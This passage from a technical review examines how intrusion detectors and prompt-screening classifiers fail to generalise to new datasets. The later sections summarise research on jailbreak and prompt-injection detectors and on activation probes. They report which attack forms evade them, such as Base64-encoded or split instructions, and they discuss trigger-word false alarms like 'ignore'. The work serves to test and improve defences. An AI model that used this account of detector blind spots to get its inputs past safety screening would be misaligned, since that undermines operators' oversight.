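| Isolation forest | 0.958 | 0.588 | 0.906 | 0.643 |
| Autoencoder | 0.978 | 0.575 | 0.920 | 0.643 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.971 | 0.774 | 0.942 | 0.641 |

Verkerken and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 25.6% when detectors were tested on a different dataset. This is a relative decline, from about 90% to 67%. About 73% of the test records were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have been more accurate than the cross-dataset average.

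Verkerken and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the different attacks in the two datasets. For example, their version of the 2018 data had no labelled port scans, which had been easy to detect in the 2017 data. But different attacks can't explain why the autoencoder's AUROC on the 2018 test data was 0.920 after training on normal traffic from 2018 and 0.643 after training on normal traffic from 2017, because both versions were tested on the same attacks. Neither version learned from attacks, although some labelled attacks were used to choose their settings. Most of the difference must therefore come from the normal traffic and how it was recorded.

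The same software imitated normal users in both datasets. The main change was from a network of 14 machines to one of 500 in a commercial cloud. Two unrelated organisations are likely to differ more than this.

The alarm threshold did not transfer either. The one-class support vector machine, trained on 2018 data, had the highest AUROC in any cross-dataset test, 0.774. But with its original threshold, it flagged more than 99% of both the attacks and the normal traffic in the 2017 data. An operator could see this problem immediately and choose a new threshold from local traffic.

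### Separating the causes of failure

A cross-dataset test can fail because of new attacks, new normal traffic or different feature extraction. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it helps to change only one of these factors at a time.

The leave-one-family-out test isolates the effect of new attacks by keeping the network and feature extraction the same. In this test on CIC-IDS2017, the random forest's detection rate fell from 100% to an average of 76%, and the neural networks' rates fell from more than 99% to about 25%.

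Testing a known attack on another network shows whether changes other than a new attack type also affect detection. Cantone and colleagues trained classifiers on one type of attack at a time and tested them on the same type in the other dataset. For seven common types, including several denial-of-service tools and password guessing, only 40 of 112 combinations of classifier and datasets had an MCC above 0.5. No combination reached that level for slow HTTP attacks, infiltration or three kinds of web attack. The web attacks and infiltration had very few training examples in the 2017 data, and the classifiers generally detected them poorly even when trained and tested on the same dataset.

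For some attacks, classifiers transferred between datasets in only one direction. For password guessing against file-transfer services, classifiers trained on the original 2017 data did very well on the 2018 data, but those trained on the 2018 data had an MCC below 0.01 on the 2017 data. One recording may contain a narrower version of the attack than the other. A cross-dataset test can therefore involve an unfamiliar variant even when the attack has the same name.

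The two versions of each CIC dataset show the effect of feature extraction, since both come from the same recorded packets. When classifiers were trained on 2017 data and tested on 2018 data, the average MCC was 0.31 with the original features and 0.03 with the corrected ones. In the opposite direction, it fell from 0.40 to 0.35. Errors in the original extraction program may have left similar traces in both years and so helped the classifiers transfer. The comparison is not exact, because the corrected versions also omit some traffic and have different labels.

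A model can do much worse on other datasets even when they have the same features as its training data. Cantone and colleagues describe an experiment by Popoola and colleagues (2021) with four datasets that share a feature set. A model trained on one of them had an F1 of 0.95 on that dataset and 0.79, 0.29 and 0.63 on the other three.

Training on data from several networks greatly improved the results in that experiment and in similar ones. However, Cantone and colleagues point out that the researchers tested the combined models only on networks that had contributed training data, so the improvement may mean only that each model had learned the peculiarities of every network in the test. A stricter test would leave one network at a time out of training, as the leave-one-family-out test does with attack families.

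Such a test should also reset the threshold using normal traffic from the new network, as an operator could when installing the detector. Cantone, Hossain, Verkerken and their colleagues did not report detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate on the new network. Their accuracy, F1 and MCC scores mix the effects of poor ranking and a misplaced threshold. Fixing the ranking requires new training data, but an operator can correct the threshold in a day with a sample of local traffic that contains few attacks.

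## Classifiers that screen prompts to language models

Companies that run language models often use a separate classifier to check incoming text. Some flag harmful requests. Others flag jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, or prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in an email, web page or other text the model will process. Like intrusion detectors, these classifiers can score almost perfectly on prompts from familiar sources and much worse on prompts from other sources.

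### What the classifiers read and where their training data come from

Text classifiers read the prompt itself. Many are versions of DeBERTa-v3, a small language model that developers train further on labelled prompts. Activation probes read activations, the numbers that a large language model computes internally as it processes the prompt. A probe is usually a logistic regression on the activations at the end of the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations.

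Developers usually build the training set by pooling public collections. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) combined 20 of them into a set of 61,089 harmless prompts and 15,666 injections. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) pooled 18 for training and kept nine others for testing.

Many collections contain only harmful prompts or only harmless ones, so anything that identifies the collection also predicts the label. A classifier could learn, for example, that text formatted like the office emails in the Enron collection is harmless. Campaigns cause the same problem in network data.

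### Holding out a whole collection

To measure the effect, Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a classifier to identify which of 18 collections, containing about 105,000 prompts, a prompt came from. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% using activations broken down into more specific features.

Fomin then trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones and tested them in two ways. The first was ordinary cross-validation, which split the pooled prompts at random. For the second, stricter test, Fomin merged two similar collections, leaving 17, and held out one whole collection at a time. The AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 0.996 in the first test to 0.912 in the second. For three other models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

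The fall varied greatly between collections. The table shows accuracy for the six with official test sets:

| Collection | Other prompts from it in training | Whole collection held out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
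| Safeguard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

When trained without the Enron emails, the probe flagged 17.4% of them. At that rate, an operator screening office email would get a false alarm on about one message in six.

The Llama probe has 4,096 weights but was trained on prompts from at most 17 collections. Adding more prompts from the same collections would do little to reduce overfitting, as with adding more flows from the same campaign.

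The overall AUROC may exaggerate the problem, because it pools scores from 17 separately trained probes whose scales can differ. The accuracy figures don't have this defect, but they do depend on the threshold. Single-class collections don't fully explain the gap, because it still averaged 12.5 points across five collections that contain both classes.

Fomin looked for the shortcuts directly. Of the 50 most influential features in the Llama probe, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign when some collection was left out of training. Removing these 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Other features may have replaced them, as happened when Jacobs and colleagues deleted features from nPrintML. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified a prompt's collection raised accuracy by 21 points on one held-out collection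 and lowered it by 34 on another. Some of the information that reveals a prompt's source apparently also helps to recognise attacks.

Near copies seem to matter less here than in the malware benchmarks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found no near copies shared between three prompt sources, and only 4.4% overlap within one of them. In a different corpus, 27% of the records were surplus copies, but *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that removing them changed scores by less than one point. These checks detect near-identical text and would miss prompts that share only a style or template.

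Probes trained on fewer collections did far worse. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions. Across seven language models, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. They caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections not used in their training. With Llama-3.1-8B, they caught 42% or 15% of AdvBench, depending on the training collection. Fomin's probe for the same model was trained on 16 collections and caught 91%. The studies differ in other ways, but the more varied training sources are the most likely reason Fomin's probe did better.

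### Holding out a kind of attack

Holding out a collection of prompts for testing changes the topic, the style and often the type of attack at once. To separate these changes, Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, generated 5,441 prompts in 16 categories from a common set of templates. With a random split, the classifier's accuracy was 100%, and 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

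For the stricter test, Akhi used new documents and new attack wording and left three kinds of attack out of training. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, not far above the 66.0% a classifier would get from flagging everything. The classifier caught every attack of the two familiar kinds in the test, despite the new wording. It caught 88% of the unfamiliar attacks that split an instruction into parts, but only 18% of those that disguised it with an encoding such as Base64. Training on a quarter of the data gave about the same accuracy as training on all of it, so adding examples of the same kinds of attack did not help the classifier detect new kinds.

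Other studies found milder failures. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held out one type of jailbreak at a time from the training data of a classifier based on BERT, another small language model. The classifier detected the held-out type almost perfectly when related types remained in training, but missed 8% of jailbreaks of a more distinct type. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that a detector caught an unseen attack only if its training data included a similar one. Kus and colleagues found the same dependence on related attacks in an industrial network.

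Some apparent failures occur because a classifier is tested on a task it was not built for. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2, a public injection detector, had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on an unseen one. It treats this as evidence of memorisation, but the unseen benchmark consists of plain harmful requests, not injections. Fomin also found that this detector caught none of the harmful requests.

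Differences in prompt difficulty can also mislead. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one guard model, Qwen3Guard-8B, was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 published ones. Part of the gap may arise because the new prompts were harder, since they placed requests in a professional context while the published ones were openly harmful.

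### False alarms from trigger words

A classifier that has learned to associate certain words with attacks will flag harmless prompts that contain them. Li and Liu built an early test for this, called NotInject. They compared word frequencies in injections and ordinary prompts to find candidate trigger words, then used a language model and three human reviewers to narrow these to 113, such as "ignore". They generated 339 harmless prompts, with equal numbers containing one, two and three trigger words. Four open-source injection detectors each classified fewer than 60% of the prompts correctly.

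Li and Liu also devised a remedy. They ran their classifier on each item in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it flagged, since a single word is almost never an attack. They then retrained it with 1,000 harmless prompts containing those words. The new classifier's average accuracy across attacks, ordinary prompts and NotInject was above 83%.

Newer guard models do much better on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives these false-positive rates:

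| Guard model | One trigger word | Three trigger words |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Granite | 1.8% | 10.6% |

Three of the four models still seem to rely on trigger words to some extent, since their false-positive rates rise with the number of these words. The improvement since 2024 is hard to judge because these models mainly detect harmful content, so a word like "ignore" is less likely to trigger them. Even LLaDA-Guard's perfect result on 339 prompts is compatible with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. A model can also score well on this test by flagging very little, so the test needs to be used alongside a measure of detection.

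Wang and colleagues tested whole phrasings as well as single words. They replaced the harmful part of a request with something innocent, turning "How to make a bomb" into a question about bread. Their probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts. When they reworded the innocent prompts for two of the collections, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes had therefore learned the typical form of the harmful requests. The harmless training examples came from a separate collection with its own style, so the probes could largely tell the two kinds apart by form.

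### Learning a new attack from a few examples

Developers can retrain a classifier to catch a new kind of attack once they have seen an example. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six jailbreak strategies, using one example of each. From each example, a language model generated up to 1,000 imitations that applied the same strategy to other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained a guard model on the imitations and on ordinary user prompts.

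The share of attacks that succeeded fell more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for unseen variants of them. The threshold kept refusals of harmless prompts near their original rate. An average of 12% of attacks succeeded after training on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% after training on the imitations. The imitations worked better because they varied the request while keeping the strategy, which SMOTE can't do. But the unseen variants were modifications of known strategies, so the experiment is only weak evidence about entirely new ones.

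Later studies confirm that classifiers learn new attacks quickly, but a high detection rate can also come from flagging too many safe prompts. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated a small guard model with one attack prompt at a time. Across ten attack types, the model needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate, though encoded and translated attacks took longer. The test for each new type contained only attacks, so it could not measure false alarms. On a separate set of ordinary prompts, two thirds of them unsafe, the updated model had an F1 of about 0.85. Flagging every prompt would have scored 0.80.

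Akhi checked harmless text in the same formats. Adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy on those attacks and ordinary prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%, and adding up to 120 brought no further gain. The result looks very different on 200 prompts that used new encodings and new ways of splitting text:

| Test prompts | Flagged before the 24 examples | Flagged after |
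|---|---:|---:|
| Encoded, malicious | 23% | 96% |
| Encoded, harmless | 8% | 91% |
| Split, malicious | 96% | 100% |
| Split, harmless | 23% | 65% |

The classifier had mostly learned to flag encoded text regardless of its content, because every encoded example in its training data was an attack.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, avoided this problem in a commercial product by generating harmless counterparts too. From at least 30 examples of a new threat, language models produced about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless. Some of the harmless prompts shared the attacks' format or topic. The guard model learned six threats in succession, and its F1 on each changed as follows:

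| Threat, in order of training | Original model | Just before training on it | Just after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Misinformation about territory | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Role play | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

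Training on earlier threats only slightly improved detection of later ones, while training on a few dozen examples of a later threat nearly solved the problem of detecting it. The gains also held on separate test sets for the three jailbreak techniques, which the researchers reproduced from published attacks. F1 on these sets was between 0.92 and 0.98 just after training.

The original model caught 97% of role-play attacks but also flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts. The updated model caught just as many attacks and flagged only 1.7% of the harmless prompts. A test containing only attacks would not have shown this improvement.

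An update took 16 to 24 hours, and the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. The exception was an attack in a language that the generating models handled poorly. Someone has to notice each threat before the system can be updated. Ming and colleagues found that AdaptiveGuard's novelty detector did not flag either kind of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary.

### What pretraining changes

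A prompt classifier should need fewer labelled examples than a classifier of flow records, because it starts from a model that already represents much of what words mean, while the flow classifier has to learn everything from its training data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes with one to ten examples of the rare class, using spam and dishonest answers instead of attacks. Probes on larger language models tended to need fewer examples of spam.

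Using all 1,750 normal emails, rather than one per spam message, raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045. The extra normal emails made no difference when there were 50 to 150 spam messages. This fits the earlier variance formula, under which adding normal emails to a balanced sample can at best halve the variance. This reduction matters most when there are very few spam messages.

Doubling the number of spam messages with generated ones helped the probes about as much as doubling it with real ones, but generating ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to fit the generator's style. Peng and colleagues improved their classifier with far more imitations, perhaps because they retrained a whole guard model and their imitations covered many different requests.

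The spam results cover only emails that the language model could already classify correctly when asked. The probe therefore had to find a distinction that the model had already learned, which should take fewer examples than learning a new one. The model may not have learned any distinction that would identify an unfamiliar attack.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, show that probes can also miss information the model has. Before the probe read the model's activations, they added a short instruction asking the model to classify the prompt. In tests on 13 collections, held out one at a time, this raised the average AUROC on unseen collections by up to about four points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The gain was small for Qwen3.5-9B, whose probe already did well.

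A larger pretrained model does not reliably generalise better to new collections. Wang and colleagues trained probes on two sizes of Llama with the same data, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter version caught 13% of HarmBench, compared with 29% for the 8-billion version. In Fomin's experiments, the two sizes had almost the same AUROC on held-out collections, 0.910 and 0.912. Akhi found no consistent benefit from larger versions of DeBERTa.

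None of these studies trained the same network with and without pretraining, so they don't show how many labelled examples pretraining saves. The closest comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained naive Bayes, a simple classifier with no pretraining, on counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy was above 95% for most pairs of collections when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. A high score on familiar collections therefore doesn't show that a classifier is using what its language model learned in pretraining.
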